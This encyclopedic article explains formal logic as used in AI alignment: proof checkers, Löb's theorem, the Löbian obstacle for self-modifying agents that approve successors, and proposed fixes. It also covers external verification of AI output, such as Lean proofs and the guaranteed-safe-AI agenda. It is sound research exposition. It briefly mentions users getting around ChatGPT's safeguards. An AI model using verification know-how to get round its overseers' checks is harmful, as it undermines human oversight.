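# Formal logic as a model of how an agent thinks and as a tool for checking AI from outside

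## What a proof is, and two uses for it in AI safety

Formal logic is the study of reasoning by rules so explicit that a machine can apply them using only the shapes of symbols. It has had two uses in AI alignment, the branch of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Some researchers, most of them associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, used logic to describe an imagined agent that decides what to do by proving theorems about its own actions, about the agents it might build and about other agents it meets. Others ask for a proof about something the AI has produced, such as a program, a plan or a piece of mathematics, and have people or a small program check the proof, without describing how the AI itself reasons.

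### Theories, proofs and checkers

A theory, written T, is a fixed set of axioms and inference rules. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its axioms govern zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include the principle of induction, which says that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n has it, then every number has it. PA has infinitely many axioms because it contains one induction axiom for every formula. This is acceptable because a theory requires only a mechanical test for whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains.

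A formal proof in T is a finite list of statements in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The last line is the theorem. If x′ stands for the number after x, two axioms of PA are x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′, and a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 is short:

1. 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′, from the second axiom, with 0′ for x and 0 for y.
2. 0′ + 0 = 0′, from the first axiom.
3. 0′ + 0′ = 0″, putting line 2 into line 1.

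Someone who doesn't know what addition is can still check this proof by comparing each line with the axioms and rules. The comparison always ends in a yes or a no. A checker is a small program that makes this comparison to decide whether a given text is a valid proof of a given statement.

Finding a proof is another matter. Peter Suber, a philosopher at Earlham College, warns in *Gödel's Proof* against confusing a test for "proofhood" with a test for "theoremhood". A test for proofhood takes a text and settles whether it is a proof. A test for theoremhood would take a bare statement and settle whether any proof of it exists. One can always search, by writing out every possible text in order of length and checking each. If the statement is a theorem, the search reaches a proof sooner or later, but if it is not, the search may never stop. No cleverer method cures this in general, since no algorithm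 decides which statements are theorems of PA, or of any consistent theory that contains even a modest part of it. (Some weak theories escape. Arithmetic with addition and no multiplication has a complete decision procedure.)

In practice, the work of writing proofs was a problem long before anyone ran into these limits. seL4, the core of an operating system, consists of 8,700 lines of C code. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the proofs that the code meets its specification run to about 165,000 lines, or roughly nineteen lines of proof per line of code. The paper also cites an empirical study in which the length of a proof appeared to grow with the square of the size of the statement being proved.

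AI systems now write many such proofs, and the gap between finding a proof and checking it has become easy to see. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that it runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language with a proof checker attached, which is far more than any person could read. Within a day the organisations that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library had run several independent checkers on the proof and certified both it and the statement it proves. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes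 them as adding that two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard, quoted in the International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), noted that no human yet fully understands the argument.

A proof checker confirms that a theorem's conclusion follows from its stated hypotheses, but not that those hypotheses are reasonable or that the formal statement matches what its author meant (*Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, 2026).

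### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so a proof in it gives no reason to believe the statement. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Anyone who relies on proofs wants soundness, which consistency alone does not guarantee.

Logicians can state such properties inside arithmetic, because proofs are finite strings of symbols and any finite string can be coded as a number. "The number x codes a proof of φ in T" then becomes a relation between numbers that can be checked mechanically, like "x divides y". The symbol □φ stands for the arithmetical statement that some number codes a proof of φ in T, or "T proves φ" for short. This is a different statement from φ. If φ is the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, □φ is the claim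 that a proof of φ exists in T.

In 1931 Kurt Gödel published his second incompleteness theorem, which is that no consistent theory T with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency. Consistency here is ¬□(0 = 1), the statement that T does not prove 0 = 1. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that T proves equivalent to ¬□G. If T is consistent, it does not prove G. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if ¬□(0 = 1), then G". If T also proved ¬□(0 = 1), it would prove G, which a consistent T cannot do. The theorem does not rule out a proof of T's consistency in another theory. In 1936, for example, Gerhard Gentzen proved that PA is consistent by using a stronger induction principle, which PA cannot prove.

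The theorem also gives an example of a theory that is consistent but unsound, namely PA with the added axiom that PA proves 0 = 1. This theory is consistent because PA cannot refute the new axiom, and unsound because the axiom is false.

A theory T cannot express its own soundness in a single sentence, because it cannot define truth for its own language. Logicians instead use the soundness schema, a family of sentences that contains □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ") for each sentence φ. When φ is 0 = 1, which T refutes, this amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1". That sentence states T's consistency, which a consistent T cannot prove, so a consistent T cannot prove the whole schema. Löb's theorem, from 1955, gives the exact limit, which is that T proves □φ → φ only for sentences φ that it already proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes that every sentence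 PA proves is true of the numbers, but PA can prove this about a given sentence only if it already proves that sentence.

### Internal and external use

The ways AI safety research has used proofs differ in who acts on the proof, who decides whether it is good enough, and whether the party relying on it has seen it when giving trust.

In internal use, proof is part of the rule by which an agent decides what to do. The agent looks for a proof that some action serves its goal, judges the proof by its own theory, and acts on it. No one else needs to see the proof. The case for studying such agents came from self-modification. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, set it out in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced a paper he had written with Marcello Herreshoff. An AI that improves itself may rewrite its own code many times, and if each rewrite carries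 an independent risk of disaster, the risks accumulate. At one chance in a thousand per rewrite, the system has only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand rewrites safely. Testing leaves a risk of this kind at every rewrite. A proof is as strong as its axioms, and if they are true, it adds no further risk at each step. Without promising absolute safety, Yudkowsky claimed that something like proof may suit certain kinds of self-modification at certain stages, because the early rewrites happen inside the highly predictable environment of a computer chip.

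In external use, a proof is evidence about an AI's work that something other than that AI accepts or rejects. The AI may well have written the proof, but a checker determines whether it is valid, and people, or a system they have set up, act on the result. *Formalizing Computational Paths and Fundamental Groups in Lean* (2025) describes a routine in which the mathematician states a lemma and outlines an argument, and a language model proposes a Lean script. The script rarely works unchanged, and what remains after repairs goes through Lean's checker. The soundness of the finished work does not depend on the model's reasoning or on the other software that helps to build proofs. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that the checker will reject an invalid proof produced by faulty automation.

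The most ambitious plan for external use would extend it from mathematics and code to the behaviour of AI systems in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) ask for three things: a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings; a safety specification, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which guarantees that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, ideally with a proof that others can audit. A sound upper bound on the probability of harm would also count as a guarantee. Like Yudkowsky, they criticise testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

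The remaining question, whether anyone has seen the proof when trust is given, divides two attitudes that are easy to run together. Case-by-case acceptance means believing a statement after checking a particular proof of it:

> This text is a proof in PA that 2 + 6 = 8, and I have checked every line.
> So I accept that 2 + 6 = 8.

Trust in advance means believing that whatever a reasoner will later prove is true, before seeing the proofs:

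> My colleague will spend next week proving theorems in PA, and I don't know which ones. I already accept whatever she will prove.

The difference between accepting each proof once it is checked and trusting all proofs in advance is large for a theory T that reasons about itself, though it looks slight to a person who thinks PA is sound. For any particular number n, T proves "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". If n does code a proof of φ, T proves φ by that very proof. If it doesn't, T proves that it doesn't, because checking is mechanical, and an "if" statement with a false condition holds automatically. Trusting proofs in advance requires the general claim that if some number codes a proof of φ, then φ, written □φ → φ. T proves this only when it already proves φ.

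An agent that uses proofs in its own reasoning does not always need to trust them in advance. If it has just found a proof about its next action, it can act on that proof. But when it considers a successor, meaning an agent that it builds or itself after a rewrite, it has to consider proofs that do not exist yet, because the successor will act on them. An outside checker can wait for each proof to arrive. Its users must trust the axioms and the checking program beforehand, but they do not need to trust the reasoner in general.

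### Two registers

A small example makes the two uses easier to compare. Suppose a computer has two registers, places in memory that each hold a whole number, and both are at 0. Setting them to numbers that add up to 8 and multiply to 12 (2 and 6) earns 20 dollars. Leaving both at 0 is safe but earns nothing. Any other setting costs 1,000 dollars, fifty times the reward.

A proving agent would write numbers into the registers only after proving, in its own theory, that doing so would serve its goal. An outside checker would let another program choose the numbers, and would allow the change only if it came with a valid proof that the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12.

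### Logic after the rise of trained networks

Yudkowsky conceded in 2013 that the content of his paper with Herreshoff was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He compared it to chess, where a recipe for perfect play with unlimited computing power is nowhere near a working chess computer, but somebody who cannot even state the recipe is confused about the game. A commenter under the post argued that there were so many possible models of a future AI that work on any one of them had only a tiny chance of being relevant. The commenter thought it might be better to wait until the shape of the technology became clear.

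AI took the form of trained neural networks, whose behaviour comes from adjusting billions of numbers to fit data. Nobody gives such a network a list of axioms to act on, and it does not search for a proof before each action, so alignment research built on logic looked out of date.

Some of this work continued anyway. The 2013 paper was about when an agent will approve an unlimited series of successors built on the same principles as itself, a property called tiling in the paper's title. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) still study that question, but their agents choose the action with the highest expected value and no longer have to prove that an action is good. They cite the obstacles from Löb's theorem as part of the background to this change.

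Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, reports that start-ups such as &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, are building AI systems to prove in Lean that software behaves as designed, which takes experts years by hand. He adds that someone must first write down what the software is supposed to do. Google DeepMind spent four weeks using an AI system, AlphaProof Code, to verify parts of the protocol behind the Signal messaging app. It found no new flaws, and the proofs could not be completed for older versions with known flaws, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*.

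Both lines of research drew on the same logic, but the one that changed its methods used proofs within the agent's decisions, while the one that grew used a checker to verify proofs from outside. It is an open question whether this difference explains which research survived. The pattern could also be a coincidence or the result of something else, such as money or proofs suddenly becoming easier to find.

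## An agent that acts only on proofs, and Löb's theorem

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied an agent with a goal, G, which the world either reaches or doesn't. The agent may perform an action only after proving, in its own theory, that the action leads to G. It can build another agent, and the question is when such agents will tile, with each approving the next. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* uses the word for a pattern that repeats from one agent to the next, including the agents' goals, just as copies of one tile can cover a floor of any size.

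The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed an agent of this general kind, the Gödel machine, in 2003. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) recounts that the machine rewrites any part of its own code once an internal search finds a proof in favour of the rewrite. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff examined what such a proof must contain when the new code will also act on proofs.

### What the builder has to prove

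The builder is A1 and its successor is A0. The letter b stands for an action open to A0, and also for the statement that A0 performs it, so b → G means "if A0 performs b, the goal is reached". A0 reasons in a theory T0, and □0φ means "T0 proves φ". A0 performs b only if it has proved b → G.

A1 can read A0's design, including the part that holds back every action until a valid proof arrives. (Nobody can read a neural network's design in this way.) A1 then reasons as follows:

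1. If A0 performs b, A0 has proved that b leads to the goal: b → □0(b → G).
2. If A0 has proved that b leads to the goal, then b does lead to the goal: □0(b → G) → (b → G). *This step fails when A1 and A0 use the same theory.*
3. Therefore, if A0 performs b, the goal is reached: b → G.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 by ordinary logic. If A0 performs b, then there is a proof of b → G by step 1, so b → G is true by step 2, and G follows. A1 can establish step 1 by inspecting A0's design. Step 2 belongs to the soundness schema for the theory T0.

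A1 needs this argument for every action that A0 might take, because it doesn't know which one A0 will choose. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a builder to be able to approve a successor without predicting exactly what the successor will do. If A1 could work out A0's every move, A0 would hardly be an improvement on A1. They named this requirement the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

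The three steps show that any action A0 takes is a good one, but not that A0 will take any action. A0 might search forever without finding a proof, so A1 can't prove that building A0 leads to G, and A1's own rule then forbids it to build A0. A1 could try to prove that A0's search will succeed, but this would usually require A1 to do the search itself.

The remedy is to add a harmless outcome, N, in which nothing happens. A0 may now perform b once it has proved that b leads to N or G. A1 also proves that if A0 never acts, the outcome is N. So the outcome is N or G whether or not A0 acts, and A1's rule, which has the same form, lets A1 act.

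This weakens the guarantee. It excludes disasters, but a successor that sits idle forever satisfies it. It also assumes that doing nothing is safe, as it is with the two registers, where leaving both at 0 does no harm. Doing nothing is not safe for a controller that has to keep a reactor cool. From here on, G stands for "N or G" to keep the formulas short.

### Löb's theorem, line by line

Step 2 sounds hard to deny. Andrew Critch, then a researcher at MIRI, gave an example in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) using the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open. Suppose the hypothesis is false and nobody knows it. The statement "if PA proves the hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true" still seems safe to assert. But if PA could prove that statement, then by Löb's theorem PA would also prove the hypothesis, even though it is false.

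The theorem grew out of a question from the logician Leon Henkin. Gödel had built a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and in 1952 Henkin asked whether the theory proves a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Martin Löb's answer covered far more than Henkin's sentence. His proof uses four facts about T and □, all of which hold for PA.

- Necessitation: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ. A proof is a finite text, and T can verify the steps of any particular one.
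- Distribution: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ, one more step makes a proof of ψ.
- Internal necessitation: T proves □φ → □□φ. This is the reasoning behind necessitation, carried out inside T.
- The diagonal lemma: for any sentence φ there is a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (□L → φ).

L amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". The lemma constructs L using the same coding of sentences as numbers that Gödel used for his own sentence.

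Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. The claim is that T proves φ. Each line below is a theorem of T.

1. L → (□L → φ), from the diagonal lemma, read from left to right.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), from line 1 by necessitation.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 2 by distribution.
4. □(□L → φ) → (□□L → □φ), by distribution.
5. □L → (□□L → □φ), from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → □□L, by internal necessitation.
7. □L → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
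8. □φ → φ, by assumption.
9. □L → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. L, from line 9 and the diagonal lemma, read from right to left.
11. □L, from line 10 by necessitation.
12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

Lines 1 to 7 hold for every sentence φ, true or false. The proof first uses the assumption at line 8, and four lines later T has proved φ. Henkin's sentence H is a simple example. T proves H ↔ □H, and therefore □H → H, so by Löb's theorem T proves H.

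The argument resembles Curry's paradox, which concerns the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Father Christmas exists". Suppose the sentence is true. Then what it asserts holds, and its condition is met, so Father Christmas exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Father Christmas exists. But that is what the sentence asserts, so it is true, and Father Christmas exists. Löb's L has "T proves" where Curry's sentence has "is true". Passing from the truth of a sentence to what it asserts needs no further premise, but passing from □φ to φ needs line 8. This is why Löb's argument yields a theorem about T and not a paradox.

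Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Line 8 then means that T is consistent. If T proves line 8, it also proves 0 = 1 by line 12, so a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency.

The argument doesn't need arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives Löb's theorem for any notion of knowledge or belief that obeys rules corresponding to the first three facts above, as long as the agent can form sentences that refer to themselves. Standard logics of knowledge and belief, such as S4, S5 and KD45, obey these rules. S4 and S5 also contain □φ → φ as an axiom, because nobody can know a falsehood. KD45 contains the weaker axiom that the agent does not believe a contradiction, which is line 8 for 0 = 1. Each of these logics becomes inconsistent when self-referring sentences are added. The paper concludes that most models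 of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy are built on one of these logics and are therefore unsuitable for agents that reason about their own reasoning. The problem stays hidden in normal use because the models' languages leave out self-referring sentences.

### The obstacle

When A1 and A0 both use T, applying Löb's theorem with b → G as φ shows that T proves step 2 for an action b only if T already proves b → G. So A1 can rely on A0's proof about b only if A1 could have proved b → G itself, without considering A0. For every other action, the argument stops at step 1, where A1 knows that A0 will have found a proof but cannot conclude that what A0 proved is true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

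Adding step 2 to T as an axiom does not help. If T contains the soundness schema for its own proofs, then by Löb's theorem T proves every sentence. This includes b → G for every action b, so an agent using T could find a proof in favour of anything it might do. Without the schema, a builder that uses T refuses to approve a successor that also relies on T. *The Self-Improvement Problem* describes research on this obstacle as a search for conditions under which an agent can reason about its successors without "inconsistency or conservatism".

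An agent can run into the obstacle even if it doesn't build or rewrite anything. Suppose A1 decides to wait until tomorrow, when it will have found more proofs. To show that waiting leads to the goal, it has to show that what it proves tomorrow will be true, which is step 2 again with A1 in both roles. A commenter under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* argued that such an agent is distinctive because it can look at itself, expect its beliefs to change as evidence comes in, and conclude that its decisions will get better as a result. The same discussion raised the question of why a pocket calculator, whose memory also changes, doesn't run into the obstacle. A natural answer is that a calculator never has to draw a conclusion about its own later results.

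Real machines have time only for proofs up to some length, but this does not fully remove the obstacle. For a fixed limit, T can settle the matter by checking every text below the limit, since there are finitely many. This takes far more work than the successor would do, however, and it has to be repeated for each new limit. A builder would prefer one argument that covers every limit, but Löb's theorem has a counterpart for that case. Critch's paper proves a version for proofs whose permitted length grows with a parameter k, under conditions on how fast it grows. Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, lists as an open problem how long the shortest proof of φ can be, given a proof of □φ → φ with k symbols.

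### The two registers, with a successor

The register example shows why the missing step matters. Suppose A1 can build A0 to set the two registers, and a wrong setting costs 1,000 dollars. A0 is designed to write x and y only after it proves in T that x + y = 8 and x × y = 12. Until then, it leaves the registers at 0.

Suppose first that A1 uses a stronger theory, which contains T and the statement that whatever T proves is true. A1 reads A0's design and sees that A0 writes x and y only if T proves the two equations. Whatever T proves is true, so the equations hold for any numbers A0 writes. The registers will end up either at 0 or at a winning setting, so A1 approves A0 without having to find 2 and 6.

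If A1 uses T itself, it cannot rule out that A0 will write a bad pair such as 3 and 5, which add up to 8 but multiply to 15. A1 can easily prove that 3 × 5 is not 12, but A0 would still write the pair if T also proved that 3 × 5 = 12. T would then be inconsistent, so to rule this out A1 would have to prove in T that T is consistent, which T cannot do. Even if A1 works out that 2 and 6 are the only numbers that qualify, it still can't conclude from what it knows of A0's rule that A0 won't write 3 and 5.

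A1 can still prove what A0 will do, without trusting T in general, by tracing A0's search step by step and seeing that it ends with 2 and 6. But by then A1 has done the whole job and could have written the numbers itself. The obstacle doesn't make the agent less safe here, since an agent that can't approve A0 doesn't build it, but the agent loses the ability to delegate.

In this example, a proof that T is consistent would have been enough for A1, because the equations are plain calculations and T refutes every false one. For goals that no finite calculation can settle, the builder needs a proof that T is sound.

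### A chain of weaker theories

The usual first response to the obstacle is to use a stronger theory, as in the example. T+1 is T together with the soundness schema for T. It also includes, for each formula φ(n), the statement that for every n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n). This covers actions that the builder cannot name in advance. In the same way, T+2 is T+1 together with the soundness schema for T+1, and so on. If T is sound, all these theories are sound too, since each one adds only true statements to the one before.

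An agent that uses T+3 can prove that T+2 is sound, so it can approve a successor that uses T+2. It doesn't have to examine any later generation. If the successor builds something in its turn, it will do so only after proving in T+2 that the result is good, and the first agent already accepts whatever T+2 proves. The full line of descent is:

| Agent's theory | Strongest theory on the list that its successor can use |
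|---|---|
| T+3 | T+2 |
| T+2 | T+1 |
| T+1 | T |
| T | none |

Four agents and three acts of building exhaust it. The agent that uses T can still act on its own proofs, but it cannot approve a successor that uses T or anything above it. (If T is PA, the agent can approve one that uses only a limited part of PA's induction axioms, which carries the descent on into weaker theories still.)

Some statements of the obstacle omit successors with weaker theories. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) says that full certification of what it calls a structural successor is impossible because a consistent formal system cannot prove its own soundness. That is right if the successor's theory is the same or stronger. An agent can fully certify a successor with a weaker theory, but that successor can prove less than the agent can. The paper settles for approximate trust in the successor over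 a limited period.

Starting from T+1,000 allows a chain of a thousand successors. To remove that limit, one might start above all the finite levels. The ordinals extend the counting numbers past the finite. After 0, 1, 2 and all the rest comes ω, the first infinite ordinal, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. T+ω is the theory that contains all of T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on. For each finite n, an agent that uses T+ω can prove that T+n is sound, so it can approve a successor that uses T+1,000,000 or any other finite level.

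But an agent with T+ω as its theory has to choose a finite level for its successor, because it cannot pass on its own theory and every level below ω is finite. If it chooses T+1,000,000, the line can continue for a million more successors before it ends as before. Starting at ω + 5 adds five steps before the agents get down to ω. Starting from an infinite ordinal lets the first agent put off deciding how long the chain will be, but the chain is finite from any starting point, because every strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

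### What the weaker theory loses

The chain matters more because its levels differ in what they prove about ordinary mathematics, as well as about one another. A standard example involves sequences that the logician Reuben Goodstein studied in 1944.

A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Changing every 2 into a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next number. That number is then written in powers of 3, and changing every 3 into a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the one after it. The base keeps growing by 1 at each step. From 3, which is 2 + 1, the sequence runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. From 4, which is 2², the next number is 3³ − 1 = 26. In powers of 3, 26 is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, so the number after it is 2·4² + 2·4 + 2 − 1 = 41. The next three numbers are 60, 83 and 109.

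The numbers grow for a very long time, but this sequence also reaches 0. The number of steps it takes has more than 121 million digits. Goodstein proved that such a sequence reaches 0 from any starting number.

His proof uses ordinals. At each stage, it replaces the current base with ω. The start, 2², becomes ω^ω. The next number, 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, becomes the smaller ordinal ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, and the one after that becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1, which is smaller again. Changing the base doesn't affect the ordinal, because ω replaces whatever base is in use, but subtracting 1 always lowers it. A decreasing sequence of ordinals must end, which is also why every line of successors ends. Here the sequence can end only when the number itself is 0, so every Goodstein sequence reaches 0.

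In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. PA does prove it for each starting number separately. It also proves that for every n, PA proves that the sequence from n reaches 0. But PA can't prove that for every n, the sequence from n reaches 0. PA+1 can derive this, which is Goodstein's theorem, because it contains the soundness schema for PA in the version with an unspecified number.

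This difference can affect what an agent does. A program for the two registers might take a number from a user, use the registers as working space to compute the Goodstein sequence from that number, and write 2 and 6 when the sequence reaches 0. Only the final setting counts, so if some sequence never reached 0, the working numbers would stay in the registers and the 1,000 dollars would be lost. An agent that uses PA+1 can prove before anyone types a number that the program always ends with 2 and 6, so it can run the program. The successor it can approve uses PA, which can't prove this, so the successor would have to refuse. Each generation can justify fewer actions than the one that built it, even though successors are meant to be improvements.

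### What a solution would have to do

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set four requirements for a way past the obstacle.

- Indefinite tiling. An agent should be able to approve a successor built on the same principles, which can approve another, and the series should have no last member.
- Coherent quantified belief. If an agent knows that it would accept φ(n) for each number n, it should accept that φ(n) holds for every n.
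- Reflective trust. An agent should be able to rely on the conclusions that it will itself reach later.
- Naturalistic trust. An agent should be able to rely in the same way on reasoning that takes place in some other part of the world. A successor is a physical machine in the builder's surroundings, and the builder's own hardware is too, so the agent's trust shouldn't depend on which of them does the reasoning.

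The chain of weaker theories doesn't meet the requirement of indefinite tiling, because it eventually ends. An agent that uses PA lacks coherent quantified belief. For example, it can prove that it has a proof of Goodstein's theorem for each starting number, but it can't prove the theorem itself. Every agent in the chain lacks reflective trust, because it can prove the soundness of the theories below its own but not of its own. The chain partly meets the requirement of naturalistic trust, since a builder can rely on a machine that reasons in a weaker theory, but not on one that reasons exactly as the builder does.

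If reflective trust means that T proves □φ → φ for every sentence φ, Löb's theorem rules it out for any consistent T. A consistent T also can't have coherent quantified belief in its strict form. Let φ(n) be the statement that the number n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T. T can prove that, for any n, either n codes no such proof, and T can prove this by checking, or n does code one, and T is inconsistent and so proves everything, including φ(n). T therefore proves that, for every n, it can prove φ(n). If T could conclude from this that φ(n) holds for every n, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent T.

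A consistent agent therefore can't meet the strictest form of the requirements. Researchers trying to get round this obstacle look for a weaker kind of trust that still takes the builder from step 1 to step 3.

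## Ways for a proving agent to trust its successors

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes two constructions from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper as infinite sequences of agents. Each agent can justify activating the next by a proof, and no agent's theory falls below a strength fixed at the start. Weaver, a mathematician, found the constructions clever but thought they had "a nonstandard flavor" that was probably unavoidable. He then added a third construction.

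### Theories that each trust the next

The first construction, nicknamed Marcello's waterfall after Herreshoff, is an infinite list of theories U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on. Each contains PA and trusts the next one on a condition, ψ(n), which is that the number n does not encode a contradiction in ZF. ZF is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, which is much stronger than PA and can express nearly all of mathematics. For every sentence φ, Uₙ has this axiom:

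> ψ(n) → (Uₙ₊₁ proves φ → φ)

If ZF is consistent, as most mathematicians believe, Uₙ can prove ψ(n) by checking the number n. This gives it the soundness schema for Uₙ₊₁. So an agent that uses U₁ can approve a successor that uses U₂, which can approve one that uses U₃, and so on without end. The later agents also keep the mathematics that agents lose along the chain T+3, T+2, T+1, T. If the axioms cover formulas with an unspecified number, as those of T+1 do, every Uₙ proves Goodstein's theorem, because it has the soundness schema for a theory that contains PA.

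Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about its own soundness, and no theory on this list proves its own. But a theory on the list could still be inconsistent. The argument that they are all consistent works in ZF and starts by supposing that ZF is inconsistent.

1. Suppose some number n encodes a contradiction in ZF. Then ψ(n) is false, so the extra axioms of Uₙ are true simply because their condition fails. Everything Uₙ proves is therefore true.
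2. Since Uₙ is sound, the extra axioms of the theory just before it are true, so that theory is sound as well. Repeating this step leads back to U₁.
3. So ZF proves that if ZF is inconsistent, then U₁ is consistent.

If U₁ contained a contradiction, ZF could verify the derivation line by line and then use step 3 to prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent ZF can't do this. So if ZF is consistent, U₁ is too, and the same argument works for the later theories.

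The drawback is that every theory on the list proves something false. Let E be the sentence "some number encodes a contradiction in ZF", and let P be the sentence "every theory on the list proves E".

1. Suppose PA proves P. Each Uₙ contains PA, so Uₙ also proves P, and in particular it proves that Uₙ₊₁ proves E.
2. Uₙ can now reason by cases. If ψ(n) holds, its axiom says that what Uₙ₊₁ proves is true, so E is true. If ψ(n) fails, then n encodes a contradiction in ZF, so E is true again. Either way, Uₙ proves E.
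3. This works for every n, so P is true.

PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem it proves P, and since PA is sound, every theory on the list proves E.

How much this matters depends on the agent's goal. Suppose a consistent theory that contains PA proves that no number has a certain property, and a calculation can check any given number for that property. Then no number has it, because if one did, the theory could also prove that it did and would contradict itself. So an agent whose goal is that no disaster ever happens can rely on its proofs, at least in a world where a calculation can determine what happens at each moment. A goal that something will happen at some time has the same form as E, and a consistent theory can prove false statements of that form.

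This goes wrong in the example of the two registers. Suppose the goal is for some agent in the line to eventually write 2 and 6, and each agent can either write them or leave the job to a successor. A successor writes the numbers unless it proves, in its own theory, that leaving the job to another agent leads to the goal. Its builder trusts such proofs, so the builder can conclude that the goal will be reached either way and may leave the job to the successor. Every agent in the line can reason the same way, and if they all act on it, none of them ever writes the numbers. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

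### A number that the theory leaves open

The second construction lets every agent use the same theory. It comes from Benja Fallenstein, whose work is the subject of an interview by the head of MIRI at the time. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, introduces her as a researcher at Bristol University who studied mathematical models of human and animal behaviour. She added to PA a constant, κ, which stands for a whole number that the theory never specifies. The resulting theory, Tκ, has this axiom for every formula φ:

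> If κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

She called the method parametric polymorphism, a programming term for code that works unchanged on any type of data. Here the same proofs hold whatever number κ stands for.

The axiom is safe because Tκ, unlike the theories in the waterfall, proves nothing false, whatever number κ stands for. When κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 fails, so the axiom is true, and so is everything Tκ proves. When κ is 1, the axiom means that whatever Tκ proves is true when κ is 0, which was just shown. So the axiom is true again, and so is everything Tκ proves. The same step extends the result to 2, 3 and every later number.

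Löb's theorem is not a problem here because the trust depends on κ > 0, which Tκ can't prove, since anything it proves must also be true when κ is 0. The theory does prove that if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent, and that if κ > 1, then Tκ remains consistent when κ > 0 is added as an axiom. The constant therefore serves the same purpose as the levels in the finite chain, but nobody has to specify the number of levels.

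The goal also has to include κ. An agent acts only after proving in Tκ that its action keeps the world safe for κ steps from the moment it acts. Suppose a builder knows that the act of building is itself safe and takes one step.

1. The successor will act only after proving in Tκ that its action keeps the world safe for κ steps from then on.
2. If κ > 0, the axiom lets the builder conclude that the successor's action keeps the world safe for κ − 1 steps.
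3. With the step that building takes, this makes κ steps, counted from the builder's own action.
4. If κ = 0, there is nothing to show, because the world is safe for zero steps whatever anyone does.

So the builder has proved exactly what its rule demands. The successor has the same theory and the same rule, so it can approve its own successor by the same argument. If κ were 10, the successor's proof would give the builder nine safe steps, and building the successor would supply the tenth. Someone outside the system can also conclude that the world stays safe for any number of steps, because whatever Tκ proves is true for every value of κ.

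The agent can't draw that conclusion itself. As far as it can tell, κ might be 0, in which case its successor might reason in an inconsistent theory. It builds the successor anyway, because its goal doesn't cover anything that happens after κ steps. If it learns that another machine has proved an ordinary statement about numbers, it can conclude only that, if κ > 0, the statement is true.

Goals that don't divide into steps are harder to handle. "The registers hold either zeros or a winning pair for the next κ steps" fits the method, but "someone will write the winning pair within κ steps" does not, because an agent can't prove that κ leaves any time to write the pair. Fallenstein worked on a version with infinite ordinals in which an agent could delay choosing a deadline. Another researcher's attempt to let κ stand for an ordinal failed because an ordinal such as ω has no immediate predecessor,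 so κ − 1 is undefined.

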